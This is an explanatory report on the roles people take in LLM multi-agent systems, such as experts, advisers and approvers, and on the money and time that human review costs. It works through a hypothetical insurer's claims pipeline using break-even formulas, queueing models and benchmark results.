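# Human roles in LLM agent systems and what each role costs

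## What can a person do inside a system of LLM agents?

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI model behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, chooses actions over several steps towards a goal. A plain chatbot stops after answering a message, but an agent with the goal of settling an insurance claim can look up the policy and choose its next action based on what it finds. A multi-agent system consists of several LLM agents that divide a task, exchange results or check one another. People take part in many of these systems by writing rules for the agents, doing some of the work themselves, commenting on plans and approving payments.

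The word "agent" has no agreed definition. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) quote OpenAI, which stresses that an agent completes tasks independently on a user's behalf, and Anthropic, which stresses that the model controls its own process and use of tools. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) also reports no consensus, but its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) lists the parts that an agent usually has: a model, written instructions, sometimes a memory, the ability to plan, and tools. A tool is a function that the model can call, such as a database search or a bank transfer, and one agent can serve as a tool for another. Developers also add a log of what the agent did and controls such as access limits and human approvals.

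The planner splits a task into subtasks and assigns them. Some authors call it the orchestrator or controller, and others divide the job in two. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has a planner that breaks down and schedules the work and an orchestrator that coordinates and delegates it. A central planner belongs to the supervisor pattern, where one agent calls on specialised agents as it needs them. Not every multi-agent system needs one. IMDA describes systems in which agents work in a fixed sequence, each using the previous agent's output, and "swarms" whose agents work at the same time and hand tasks to one another.

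### One claim from request to result

A hypothetical insurer's system settles 1,000 home claims a day with a planner, a document agent, a damage-estimating agent and a payment agent. A policyholder reports that a burst pipe has brought down part of her kitchen ceiling. She uploads four photographs and a plumber's invoice.

The planner reads the report and sets three subtasks: check whether the policy covers the damage, estimate the repair cost, and pay. The document agent retrieves the policy, reads the invoice, and reports that the policy covers burst pipes and that the policyholder pays the first $300. The damage-estimating agent compares the photographs with the insurer's table of repair prices and estimates the repair at $2,700. The planner subtracts the $300 and has the payment agent transfer $2,400. If the invoice had been unreadable, the document agent would have reported that, and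 the planner could have added a step to ask the policyholder for a better copy, whereas a fixed script could have handled the problem only if a programmer had foreseen it.

The insurer Allianz runs a system of this kind called Project Nemo, which it launched in Australia in July 2025 to handle claims under AUD 500 for food spoiled in power cuts. *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* is the company's own account of the project. Nemo has seven agents. One plans the work, another watches over data security, and others check the policy, the weather on the day, signs of fraud and the amount due. The seventh, an audit agent, writes a summary for a claims professional, who decides on the payment. Allianz says that a claim reaches this final review less than five minutes after filing, and that the whole claim is processed within hours or a day, down from several days.

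### Four roles and three tests

The person at the end of Nemo's process gives a verdict, but people can contribute other things too. It helps to sort contributions by what the person provides (knowledge, finished work, comments or a verdict), when they provide it (before, during or after the run, where the run is everything between request and result), and whether the system must wait for it.

In the expert role, a person supplies knowledge, data, procedures or a ready-made agent that the system uses. At the invented insurer, a loss adjuster, a specialist in assessing damage, writes the table of repair prices. She finishes it weeks before the burst pipe, so no claim has to wait for her. Discussions of human involvement easily miss people like her because they never appear on the screen where the agents work. *Developing Guidelines for Human-LLM Agent Teams* (Yurrita, Dell'Anna and colleagues,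 2026) includes people in the background, with separate guidelines for the person who interacts with an agent, the designer who structures the team and the organisation around them. The adjuster is closest to the team designer, though she may know nothing about software.

A person in the agent role does a subtask that the planner could otherwise give to an LLM agent. Suppose the photographs of the ceiling do not show whether the joists are wet. The planner sends a surveyor, who measures the damp and returns a repair estimate in the format the damage-estimating agent would have used. The payment has to wait for the surveyor's estimate, but the document agent can keep checking the policy in the meantime.

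An adviser comments on or edits the plan, which the agents then carry out. For example, after a storm, the planner drafts a plan for a house with a collapsed roof. A team leader reads it and writes that the system should check the policy's flood exclusion before it spends anything on an estimate. The system's designers can make the agents wait until she has read each plan, or let them start work and pass on her comments as they arrive.

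The judge role has two forms. In approval, a person decides whether a proposed action goes ahead. For example, a payments officer sees that the payment agent is about to transfer $48,000 and releases or stops the money. In arbitration, a person decides between competing outputs, such as when the document agent attributes a stain to last week's storm and the damage-estimating agent attributes it to years of slow leakage. The payment, or any work that depends on the disputed finding, waits until the person decides. Software can also fill this role. *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes leader agents that arbitrate conflicts and critic agents that assess the output of others, so a designer has to choose a person over available software, much as with the surveyor.

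A person's role depends on what they contribute, not on their job title. The loss adjuster may hold one role when writing prices and another when approving payments. Some people who look at the system's work hold none of the four roles. For example, an auditor who reads a sample of last month's settled claims decides nothing about them, because they have already been paid. If she turns her findings into a new rule for the document agent, she takes the expert role, because she has supplied knowledge for later runs.

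### Live questions and binding comments

The tests sometimes give different results. For example, the document agent might fail to interpret an obscure clause in a policy from 1988 and ask the loss adjuster about it. This is a deferral, in which an agent passes a question to a person instead of answering it. The condition that causes a system to call a person is the trigger, which here is the agent's failure to interpret the clause. The adjuster provides knowledge, as an expert does, but she provides it in the middle of a run that has stopped to wait for her.

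*SemaClaw* (2026), which presents software for running personal agents, distinguishes two kinds of pause. When an agent tries to use a tool that needs consent, the software halts and asks the user to approve, deny or modify the call. When the agent lacks information, it asks the user a question, and the answer comes back in the same form as the result of a tool call. The run stops at the same point in both cases, so the difference between an expert and a judge lies in what the person hands over, not in the wait. It therefore makes sense to define the role by what the person contributes, and to treat timing and waiting as part of its cost. The adjuster who explains the clause is an expert, even though the run waits for her as it would for a judge. If she took the file away, read the whole policy and returned a finding on cover, she would have done the document agent's subtask and moved into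 the agent role.

The team leader's comment is hard to classify if the insurer requires the planner to adopt whatever she writes. Her comment then binds the system as a verdict does, but it changes what the plan contains, whereas a verdict approves or blocks the plan. Her role depends on what happens if she says nothing. She is a powerful adviser if the agents proceed with the plan as drafted, and a judge with a veto if nothing can start until she signs. Some people will do both, by rewriting a step and then signing, and it is more accurate to count two contributions than to force them into one role.

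### In the loop and on the loop

Human-in-the-loop means that the system waits for a person's input before it continues. Human-on-the-loop means that the system continues unless a person watching it steps in. A payments officer is in the loop if every transfer needs her approval, and on the loop if transfers go out automatically while she watches a dashboard with a stop button. She acts as a judge in both arrangements, but in the second her silence counts as consent.

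*Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) makes the same distinction and adds a third position, out of the loop, for an agent that acts alone with occasional guidance. In the public collection of coding-agent loops it examines, 36% include human approval, mostly for actions that are destructive, financial or external, or that affect software already in use. Designers can therefore put a person in the loop for some actions and not for others. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) lists the usual arrangements: approval before every consequential action, review of a result before the system commits it, and escalation, where the agent runs freely until a risk signal halts it. At the insurer, a payment above $10,000 could be such a signal.

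In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) use "human-in-the-loop" much more loosely, to include people who give feedback, validate output, make decisions or label data, even though nothing need wait for a person who labels data. They trace this breadth to three traditions that have merged: aviation, where an operator prevents harm; work on autonomous weapons, where a person authorises a consequential act; and machine learning, where a person's responses help to train the model. They also warn of approval fatigue, in which people who must approve many requests stop paying close attention.

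*A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026), by contrast, defines "human-in-the-loop" in a way that excludes many systems now given that label. It reserves the term for systems in which the AI drives most decisions and people intervene selectively, and uses "AI-in-the-loop" for those in which people keep the final decision and software supplies analysis. By that standard Project Nemo, where a professional decides every payout, is AI-in-the-loop, although Allianz calls it human-in-the-loop. Defining the term by whether the system waits for a person avoids this dispute, because an observer can check whether the system stops without settling who is in charge.

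### How other schemes sort the same people

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers designed it to operate without user involvement. The paper treats autonomy as a choice separate from capability, so a very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. The paper's five levels are named after the user's role. It illustrates them by following one request, for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, through all five.

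An operator plans the research, while the agent suggests search queries and completes code on demand. A collaborator edits the agent's draft plan directly, keeps some of the work (for example, the hypotheses and the data analysis) and can take over the agent's share at any time. A consultant comments on the plan and the agent regenerates it, but the agent leads and the consultant may have no way to take control. An approver sees the plan only for information, and the agent contacts the approver when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to take a consequential action. An observer can only read the logs and press an emergency off-switch.

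The survey *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) starts with what a person gives the agent. It distinguishes information (login details, expertise, constraints, clarifications), feedback (from a simple rating to a detailed correction) and control (the power to override, redirect or halt). It also sorts feedback by whether it comes before, during or after the task. These distinctions are close to the first two tests above, and the four roles draw more on this approach than on levels of autonomy.

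Placing the insurer's people in the two schemes takes some interpretation, and the results diverge.

| Contribution | Role | Feng and colleagues | Zou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss adjuster writes the price table before the run | Expert | No place | Information |
| Employee enters a password that an agent lacks | Expert | Approver | Information |
| Surveyor inspects the ceiling | Agent | Collaborator | No clear place among the three |
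| Team leader comments on the plan | Adviser | Consultant, or collaborator if she edits it herself | Feedback |
| Officer releases or stops a payment | Judge | Approver | Control |
| Officer chooses between two agents' findings | Judge | No clear place | Feedback |

The gaps in the third column come largely from Feng and colleagues' definition of a user as the person or AI that issues the initial request. Read strictly, that definition makes the planner the document agent's user, and the payments officer, who never requested anything, isn't a user of any agent. Their levels also rate one agent at a time. The insurer could run its payment agent at the approver level and its document agent at the observer level, and the system as a whole would have no single level. The four roles have a gap too, because they assume the planner is software and so exclude an operator, who does the planning in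 person.

Zou and colleagues divide the judge's work into two categories. They class choosing the better of two outputs as feedback, because it is a preference ranking, and stopping a payment as control. This report keeps both in one role because both determine what the system does next, but the survey's division is a fair reminder that they require different skills. The survey also includes implicit feedback, such as preferences that an agent infers from a person's clicks and purchases. That person doesn't give the feedback on purpose and occupies none of the four roles.

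Even schemes based on the same source differ. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting a company's agents by risk, adopts the five levels of Feng and colleagues unchanged. IMDA adapts them into four and drops the consultant, so a person who only advises has no separate level. The meaning of "consultant" also varies. In an older scale by Morris and colleagues, which Lassiter and Bent cover, the AI is the consultant and the person receives the advice.

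For these reasons, the four roles are a working classification, not a standard one. *Who Does What?* (2026), a study of LLMs' roles in human decision-making, reports no common framework for describing how people and LLMs share that work. Other classifications suit other purposes. *HAS-Bench* (2026), a test suite for systems that combine people and agents, sorts situations by why they need a person, for instance because only the person knows a fact or because an action requires authorisation. What the person hands over is the better starting point for working out what a person costs, because a price table written once can serve 1,000 claims a day, while a verdict on a payment serves one claim.

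## What does a person's contribution cost in money and time?

A payments officer who reads every claim costs the insurer more than her wages. Each claim waits in a queue until she reaches it, work that depends on the payment stops in the meantime, and she sometimes rejects a claim that the agents had settled correctly. These costs recur with every claim, so overspending by a few dollars on each decision adds up to thousands of dollars a day.

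### The parts of the bill

Paid working time is the easiest part of the cost to count. Developers at large organisations spend 10–15% of their working hours reviewing code, according to *The End of Code Review* (2026), a position paper that argues for having agents do this work.

People are also paid for the time they spend regaining context. An officer who has just finished a phone call has to reopen the claim, find the policy and recall how it treats slow leaks before she can judge anything. If this takes two minutes and the judgement takes four, the insurer pays for six. Showing the invoice next to the relevant clause might then save more than using a quicker officer, but the insurer can't see this from a timesheet that records only the total.

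An open case costs money even when nobody is working on it. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) presents a mathematical model of a firm that sends some of its cases to human experts. The model separates a fixed labour cost per case from a congestion cost that builds up for as long as cases stay open. The paper's examples of congestion costs are broken service agreements and departing customers. In the model, a queue of 20 cases can cost more than twice as much per hour as a queue of 10.

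A late verdict also holds up any work that depends on it. Idle agents cost almost nothing, but a plasterer who won't start without a deposit may take another job. But a review that runs alongside slower work may cause no delay. If the document agent needs ten more minutes with the policy, an eight-minute review of the photographs doesn't change the payment date.

Finally, the officer may reject a correct estimate. The agents then redo it, the policyholder complains, and a second employee reopens the file. A record of the errors reviewers caught leaves out this extra work, so reviewers who reject too much can look better than they are.

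### When does a review pay for itself?

A review saves money only if the claim contains an error, the officer notices it, and the error would have cost something. Call the probability of an error p, the catch rate r and the loss per error L. The expected saving per claim is then p × r × L. The insurer pays for the review whether or not there is an error to find. That cost is the officer's labour, c, plus the cost of an hour's delay, d, times the wait in hours, t. Review therefore pays when

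p × r × L > c + d × t

The insurer's numbers in this example are invented. If 4% of claims contain an error, each error costs $500, and the officer catches 60% of them, review saves 0.04 × 0.60 × $500 = $12 a claim. The officer spends six minutes on each claim at $60 an hour, which costs $6, and the claim waits two hours at $1 an hour, which costs another $2. The insurer therefore gains $12 − $8 = $4 a claim, or $4,000 a day on 1,000 claims. Sixteen of the 40 daily errors still get through, at a cost of $8,000, so review can be well worth its cost even when the insurer needs to focus most of its attention elsewhere.

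If the other numbers stay fixed, the gain disappears when the error rate falls to 2.7%, the catch rate falls to 40%, the loss falls to $333, or the wait grows to six hours. The catch rate is the hardest of these to measure, because nobody notices an error the officer misses until someone complains.

The error rate p must be measured among the claims that reach the officer. If the insurer adds a software check that removes half the errors, p drops to 2%, and her review saves $6 a claim, $2 less than it costs. *The End of Code Review* argues similarly that as coding agents catch more defects, fewer remain for people to find, while the cost of human review stays the same. The paper concludes that human review is already no longer worth its cost. The rule does imply that review becomes less worthwhile as agents catch more defects, but whether it is still worth its cost depends on p and L, and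 a missed defect costs far more in a payment system than in a prototype.

Catching an error prevents the loss but leaves a repair to pay for, so L should be the loss minus the cost of the repair. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, makes this subtraction in a model of how long a person should check AI output. He borrows from search theory the assumption that steady checking finds the same fraction of the remaining errors in every equal stretch of time. On that assumption, a second six minutes would catch 60% of the errors the officer missed in the first six, raising her catch rate to 84%. That would save another $4.80 a claim but add $6 in labour. The longer review would still save the insurer a net $2.80 a claim on average, but the shorter one would save more.

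Lijo also derives from the same model that someone who always checks for the best length of time lets errors through at a constant rate, however good the AI is, until the AI is so good that checking is no longer worth the time. A better AI therefore saves checking time before it improves the final work. He shows that this holds only approximately under other assumptions about how people find errors, and he has not tested it on people.

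A company that wants to stop reviewing needs evidence that p is low. Lijo uses a standard statistical bound, which says that if k audited cases in a row contain no error, the true rate is below roughly 3/k with 95% confidence. The insurer would need 111 clean claims in a row to show that its error rate is under the break-even 2.7%. Guessing the rate instead can create more work than it saves. Lijo told AI reviewers that a drafting model put a wrong figure in 3% of its briefs when the true rate was 30%. They skipped most of their checks and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when they were told the true rate. Based on the times given in their instructions, they saved 21 minutes of checking per brief and caused 135 minutes of later work. The experiment covers one reviewer model and no people, but the arithmetic would be the same for an officer who trusted the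 agents too much.

Wrongful rejections need one more term. Let f be the probability that the officer rejects a correct claim, and W the cost of each such rejection. Since a share 1 − p of claims are correct, review pays when

p × r × L > c + d × t + (1 − p) × f × W

If the officer rejects 2% of correct claims and each rejection costs $50 in rework and phone calls, the term comes to 0.96 × 0.02 × $50 = $0.96. The net gain drops from $4 to $3.04 a claim, and it becomes a loss if she rejects more than 8.3% of correct claims.

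*When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) gives a closely related formula for what a company gains by reviewing fewer payments for fraud. The company saves the labour cost of every review it drops, and it gains whenever software blocks a fraud that a reviewer would have missed. It loses the frauds that software approves and a reviewer would have caught, plus a fraction of the value of legitimate transactions that software blocks. If the insurer dropped all 1,000 reviews and its software blocked nothing, it would lose 60% of $20,000 in errors, or $12,000. Dropping review would therefore break even at a labour cost of $12 a claim, the same figure as before. The formula understates the cost of human review because it omits delay and counts wrongful blocking by software but not by reviewers.

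Both rules treat a claim as one decision. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026), a framework for estimating oversight costs before an agent goes live, adds up the costs of the decisions within each case. Suppose a claim takes five decisions, each costing $0.05 if software makes it and $6 if a person does. The claim costs $6.20 if a person makes one of the decisions and $12.15 if a person makes two. The framework adds a penalty for errors only to decisions that software makes alone, so it treats every decision sent to a person as correct. At the insurer's 60% catch rate, it would leave out the $8,000 a day in missed errors.

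### Why waits grow sharply near full capacity

The two-hour wait in the insurer's numbers depends on how busy the officer is. At six minutes a claim, she can clear ten an hour. If eight arrive each hour, at random moments, the mean time from arrival to decision is 30 minutes, including the six she spends on the claim. If arrivals rise by less than a fifth, to 9.5 an hour, the mean time quadruples to two hours.

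In the simplest model of a queue, the mean time in the system is 1 / (μ − λ), where μ is the number of claims the officer can clear per hour and λ is the number that arrive. The time therefore depends on her spare capacity, μ − λ. If she can clear ten claims an hour, she has room for two more per hour when eight arrive, but only half a claim more when 9.5 arrive. If a burst leaves four extra claims on her desk, she needs about two hours to clear them at the lower arrival rate and eight at the higher, and new bursts arrive in the meantime. Quiet spells don't make up for this, because she cannot review claims before they arrive.

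| Arrivals per hour | Officer's time in use | Mean number of open cases | Mean time from arrival to decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 1 | 12 minutes |
| 8 | 80% | 4 | 30 minutes |
| 9 | 90% | 9 | 1 hour |
| 9.5 | 95% | 19 | 2 hours |
| 9.9 | 99% | 99 | 10 hours |

The model makes strong assumptions. It assumes that claims arrive independently at a steady average rate and that review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few long ones. It also assumes that one officer takes the claims in order, never tires, and has a queue of unlimited length. The times are long-run averages, so an officer who starts every morning with no backlog would see shorter waits for much of the day, while 200 claims arriving at once after a storm would make waits longer. If every review took exactly six minutes, the mean time at 9.5 arrivals per hour would be 63 minutes instead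 of two hours, but it would still rise steeply as the officer approached full capacity.

Faster agents can lengthen the queue for human review. *Queue & AI* (2026) models an organisation in which AI drafts take people almost no time to produce, but a person must still check each one, and some come back for rework when the check misses an error. Returned cases matter most when the reviewer has little time to spare. If a claims officer receives nine new claims an hour and one review in 20 leads to a second review, her load is almost 9.5 claims an hour, and the time a claim spends at her desk on each visit rises from one hour to 1.9 hours.

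Officers finish claims much sooner when they share a queue. The insurer's 1,000 claims, spread over an eight-hour day, come to 125 an hour. If 13 officers had separate queues, each would receive about 9.6 claims an hour, and a claim would take 2.6 hours on average. If they all took the next claim from one shared queue, the average would be about 16 minutes by the standard formula for several servers, because no officer would sit idle while a claim waited for a colleague. The cost of delay would fall from the $2 a claim in the base numbers to about $0.27. This works only if every officer can handle every claim, which is less likely for specialists such as the loss adjuster.

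Spare capacity also costs money. The $6 in the break-even calculation covers only the minutes the officer works, but an insurer usually pays her for the whole hour. With one officer and 9.5 arrivals an hour, labour costs $6.32 a claim and waiting costs $2. With eight arrivals, labour costs $7.50 and waiting costs $0.50, so the total falls from $8.32 to $8.00 even though she is idle a fifth of the time. With these numbers, the total is lowest near 8.9 arrivals an hour. A higher cost of delay would justify more idle time.

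For some actions, a person must respond by a deadline, and each hour of delay also has a cost. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, compares the expected wait for a person with the time during which someone can still undo the action cheaply. Suppose the insurer can recall a transfer within an hour. With a mean wait of 30 minutes, 14% of cases in the simple queue would still take longer than an hour, and with a mean of two hours, 61% would. SARC's remedies are to add staff, send fewer cases to people, or forbid the action. If nobody can respond in time, it requires the system to treat the action as denied. That protects the insurer from bad payments, but every correct payment it stops adds to the cost of wrongful rejections.

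### Try the model, review the draft, redo it if it is bad

A company that uses people to fix bad work pays for their time differently. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) calculate how much time an expert would save by trying an AI model before doing a task herself. GDPval is OpenAI's test of models on realistic professional tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing legal documents, spreadsheets and care plans. Other experts compare the model's work with a professional's without being told which is which.

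The expert first has the model generate a draft, and then reviews it. If the draft is acceptable, she is finished. Otherwise she does the whole task from the beginning. She always spends the generation and review time, and she spends the full human time only on the drafts she rejects, so

expected time = generation time + review time + (1 − acceptance rate) × human time

On the 220 tasks that OpenAI has released publicly, an expert needed an average of 404 minutes to do a task without AI and 109 minutes to review a model's work. GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as the expert, which implies about 4.5 minutes a draft, and graders preferred its work 39.0% of the time. If the expert reviews one draft and does the task themselves in the other 61% of cases, the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. The speedup is 404/360, or 1.12, which matches the paper. The same calculation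 in dollars, with $361 for the expert's work, $86 for the review and under $1 for the model, gives the paper's cost improvement of 1.18. If the expert instead keeps asking for new drafts until one is acceptable, the paper's figures rise to 1.39 for time and 1.63 for cost.

Trying the model saves time only if the expert accepts more than about 28% of its outputs, which is generation plus review time divided by the time the expert takes working alone. GPT-4o's acceptance rate was 12.5%, so using it took the expert longer than working alone. Even a perfect, instantaneous model could make this workflow only 3.7 times faster, because each review would still take 109 minutes and the speedup can't exceed the ratio of the expert's solo time to review time.

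These results use proxies. Review time is how long graders took to assess the work, and human time is the experts' own estimate, checked by other professionals. The acceptance rate is the share of drafts that graders preferred to a professional's, although a client might accept a slightly worse one. The most common rating for GPT-5's losing drafts was "acceptable but subpar". The results also assume that a losing draft is completely redone, which is excessive if the only fault is a wrong date. Lijo therefore varies the time spent on repairs from nothing to a full redo, and finds that GPT-5's speedup could be anywhere from 1.12 to 3.56.

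Newer models have raised the acceptance rate, but the size of the increase depends on whether ties count as acceptable. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2 beat or tied with professionals in 70.9% of comparisons and clearly won 49.8%. It also reports that the model was more than 11 times as fast as the experts, or took at most 37 minutes a task. With the review time unchanged, the formula gives a speedup of at least 1.5 if ties count as acceptable and 1.2 if they don't. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* lists 84.9% wins or ties, which would give a speedup of at most 2.4, even if drafts took no time to generate. These are the company's own scores. The *GDPval* poster for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference also has higher scores, with the top model at roughly 74% wins or ties, but no new measurement of review time. As models improve, the speedup depends more and more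 on the old review time of 109 minutes.

Practical work may be slower than the formula suggests. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of the economic value AI systems produce per unit of energy, uses records of experts completing GDPval tasks with AI. The records include time spent on setup, monitoring, review, correction and waiting for the model, and on some tasks the total can exceed the time an expert needs alone. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, also point out that such test tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. Patwardhan and colleagues found that GPT-5 did worse when they shortened the instructions and left it to work out the context, as an agent often must with a real request.

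The formula's largest omission is the cost of errors that remain after review. It assumes that the expert judges drafts perfectly and makes no mistakes in her own work, and Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out catastrophic mistakes. About 3% of GPT-5's losing drafts contained such mistakes, for instance a wrong diagnosis.

Lijo shows how much this can matter using an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave consultants a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes, compared with 37.7 for those without AI, but only 60.0% of their answers were correct, compared with 84.5%. They saved 11.5 minutes per answer but made 24.5 more errors per 100 answers, which works out to 47 minutes saved per extra error. Using GPT-4 on this task therefore saved time overall only if someone could later find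 and fix a wrong answer in less than 47 minutes.

### How much of the running cost is human?

McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* (2026) estimates that human oversight often accounts for 70–75% of the variable running costs of a customer-service agent in banking. Tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, account for 20–25%. In another banking workflow, onboarding new customers, McKinsey expects people to review 10–20% of runs, so oversight can be expensive even when most cases get no human review.

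These shares come from a consultancy's own analysis, not a controlled measurement, and they leave out fixed costs such as servers and the data scientists who maintain the agent. McKinsey's other figures suggest that these fixed costs are large. It estimates that onboarding 2,500 customers a year with a conversational agent costs $10,000–15,000 and onboarding 5,000 costs $15,000–20,000, so the second 2,500 add about $5,000. If the first 2,500 have the same variable cost, and oversight makes up 70–75% of it as in customer service, people account for about 23–38% of the total at the smaller volume. That share would grow with volume, because the number of reviews rises while the fixed costs stay the same. McKinsey also notes that coding agents use far more tokens, and that people may have less to do in predictable workflows with few compliance rules.

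Other publications repeat the estimate without testing it. *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, an opinion piece in The Business Times by an executive at the database company MongoDB, cites McKinsey's estimated shares and adds that they will differ across workflows. It calls for evidence on which human checkpoints catch serious problems and which only add delay.

The nearest independent figures measure the amount of review, not its share of costs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. At the insurer's volume and its $6 of labour per review, the second system would cost $576 a day less to review, a difference that a comparison of accuracy alone would not show.

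## What do human experts supply, and when does it pay?

An expert's written instructions can be used for thousands of claims, so the expert role can cost very little per claim. But it saves money only if the agents make fewer errors with the instructions than without them, and only while the instructions stay correct.

### What experts hand over

An expert can supply examples for a model to learn from. At the insurer, a claims handler might label old claims with the correct payout, or write demonstrations showing each step she took to reach it. Engineers then train the model on these examples, which changes its weights, the numbers that determine its output. Nobody can correct a single rule by editing the weights, so if the insurer raises the deductible from $300 to $500, the handler has to relabel the affected claims and the engineers have to retrain the model.

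Written procedures, which developers often call skills, are easier to correct. The loss adjuster can change $300 to $500 in a minute, although someone must first notice that the figure is wrong. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines a skill as a reusable folder containing a file of plain-language instructions and sometimes scripts, templates or reference documents. The agent starts with only the name and a short description of each skill, and loads the full instructions when a description seems to fit the task. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) gives examples of doctors who write treatment procedures and engineers who write troubleshooting guides, and notes that collections written by hand are slow to grow and maintain.

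A specialist can also build a whole agent. Suppose a firm of structural engineers builds one that assesses subsidence, with its own instructions, ground-movement maps and calculation tools. The insurer adds it to a registry, a list of each agent's name, purpose and required inputs. When a policyholder reports cracks in a wall, the planner finds the agent, sends it the photographs and gets a finding back. Unlike a skill, which the document agent would load and follow itself, the subsidence agent runs separately, so the engineers can keep their maps private and charge for each call. The engineers also maintain the agent, whose answers can get worse when the maps age or when the engineers switch to a new model that responds differently to the old instructions. The insurer may not see either change, so it needs its own test claims.

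Finally, an expert can answer questions during a run, as the adjuster did when the document agent could not interpret a clause from 1988. Her answer is added to the agent's context and used immediately, so it has no time to go out of date. But unless someone stores it, the same question will come up on the next claim under that policy, and the insurer will pay for the answer again.

### Paying once or paying every time

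Suppose the adjuster spends 40 hours on a procedure at $150 an hour, costing the insurer $6,000, and the share of claims with an error falls from 4% to 2%. If each error costs $500, the insurer saves 0.02 × $500 = $10 a claim and recovers the $6,000 after 600 claims, before the end of the first day. Human review of all 1,000 daily claims costs $6,000 in labour every day.

The $10 figure applies only if nobody reviews the claims afterwards, because an officer who catches 60% of errors would have found many of the ones that the procedure prevents. With review at the earlier figure of $8 a claim, the expected costs are as follows.

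| Arrangement | Errors that remain | Review | Total per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $20 | $0 | $20 |
| Review only | $8 | $8 | $16 |
| Procedure only | $10 | $0 | $10 |
| Both | $4 | $8 | $12 |

If the insurer already reviews every claim and keeps doing so, the procedure saves $4 a claim and pays for itself after 1,500 claims. If the insurer stops reviewing, the saving is $6 a claim and the procedure pays for itself after 1,000. Stopping is cheaper here because the 2% error rate is below the 2.7% at which review breaks even. The table assumes that the officer would still catch 60% of the remaining errors, although they may be harder to spot than the ones the procedure removed.

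Maintenance matters little at this volume. Let F be the cost of writing the procedure, s the saving per claim, M the monthly cost of upkeep and V the number of claims a month. The procedure pays for itself after

F / (s − M/V) claims.

If the adjuster spends eight hours a month on updates, M is $1,200. With 20,000 claims a month, upkeep costs six cents a claim and the break-even point moves from 600 claims to 604. For a rarer kind of claim, with 300 cases a month, upkeep costs $4 a claim, and the insurer needs 1,000 claims to break even, which takes more than three months. At 120 cases a month, upkeep uses up the entire saving, so the procedure never pays for itself.

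It's worth paying someone to watch for changes that would make the procedure wrong, even if she rarely finds one, because an outdated procedure can cost far more than keeping it current. If builders' prices rise and the error rate climbs to 6% because nobody updated the procedure, each claim costs $10 more than it would with no procedure. At 1,000 claims a day, that adds $10,000 in a single day, which can be more than the adjuster's original 40 hours cost.

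By contrast, the cost of live answers grows with each question. If the adjuster needs 15 minutes for a question, each answer costs $37.50 plus the delay, and 160 answers cost as much as the procedure. If 2% of claims raised a question that the procedure could settle, the insurer would spend $750 a day on answers, and the procedure would pay for itself in eight days even if it prevented no errors. For a 1988 clause that comes up twice a year, asking the adjuster each time is cheaper.

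### What procedures added in controlled tests

The calculation depends on how much skills are assumed to reduce the error rate. The best evidence on whether they reduce it comes from Li and colleagues, who collected 87 tasks in eight fields, including finance, cybersecurity and natural science, each with skills that people had selected and checked. They tested 18 combinations of a model and a harness, which is the software that connects a model to files and tools. Each combination attempted every task three times with the skills and three times without, and automatic tests checked whether the result was correct.

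The skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 percentage points. Skills helped most in natural science, by 28.8 points, and least in mathematics, by 9.7. In one task, agents had to identify river stations at risk of flooding. Without a skill, they improvised statistics and passed 1.9% of the time. The skill named the standard method that US government hydrologists use and gave the function calls to run it, and the pass rate rose to 68.5%. A hydrologist could write these instructions quickly, and most of the agents needed them.

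The failure rate therefore fell by about a quarter. If the insurer's errors fell in the same proportion, from 4% to 3%, the procedure would save $5 a claim and pay for itself after 1,200 claims instead of 600. This comparison is rough because the benchmark's tasks are much harder than an ordinary home claim.

The benchmark also favours skills. Its reviewers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. They chose skills from the top quarter by quality, with a mean score of 10.1 out of 12, compared with 6.2 for skills in public collections. The check for AI-generated text covered the task instructions but not the skills, so "curated" means that a person vouched for the content, not necessarily that an expert wrote all of it.

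Skills made results worse on 13 of the 87 tasks. Li and colleagues compared the agents' records on some of these and found skills that prescribed a complicated method where a simple one would do, or that steered the agent towards software it could not debug. The longest skills added only 0.7 points, compared with 21.5 for skills of standard length, though only five tasks had skills that long. Instead of a manual, the adjuster would do better to write two pages that include a tested price calculation and state which claims they don't cover.

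A good procedure helps only if the agent uses it. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) reports tests on 84 of the same tasks. The agent was first told to load the right skills, then left to choose which skills to load, and then given irrelevant skills alongside the right ones. Performance dropped substantially across these conditions. A planner that picks from a registry of expert-built agents makes a similar choice. If it calls the subsidence agent on only 70% of the claims that need it, the insurer gets at most 70% of the benefit, however good the engineers' work is.

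### Can models write the procedures themselves?

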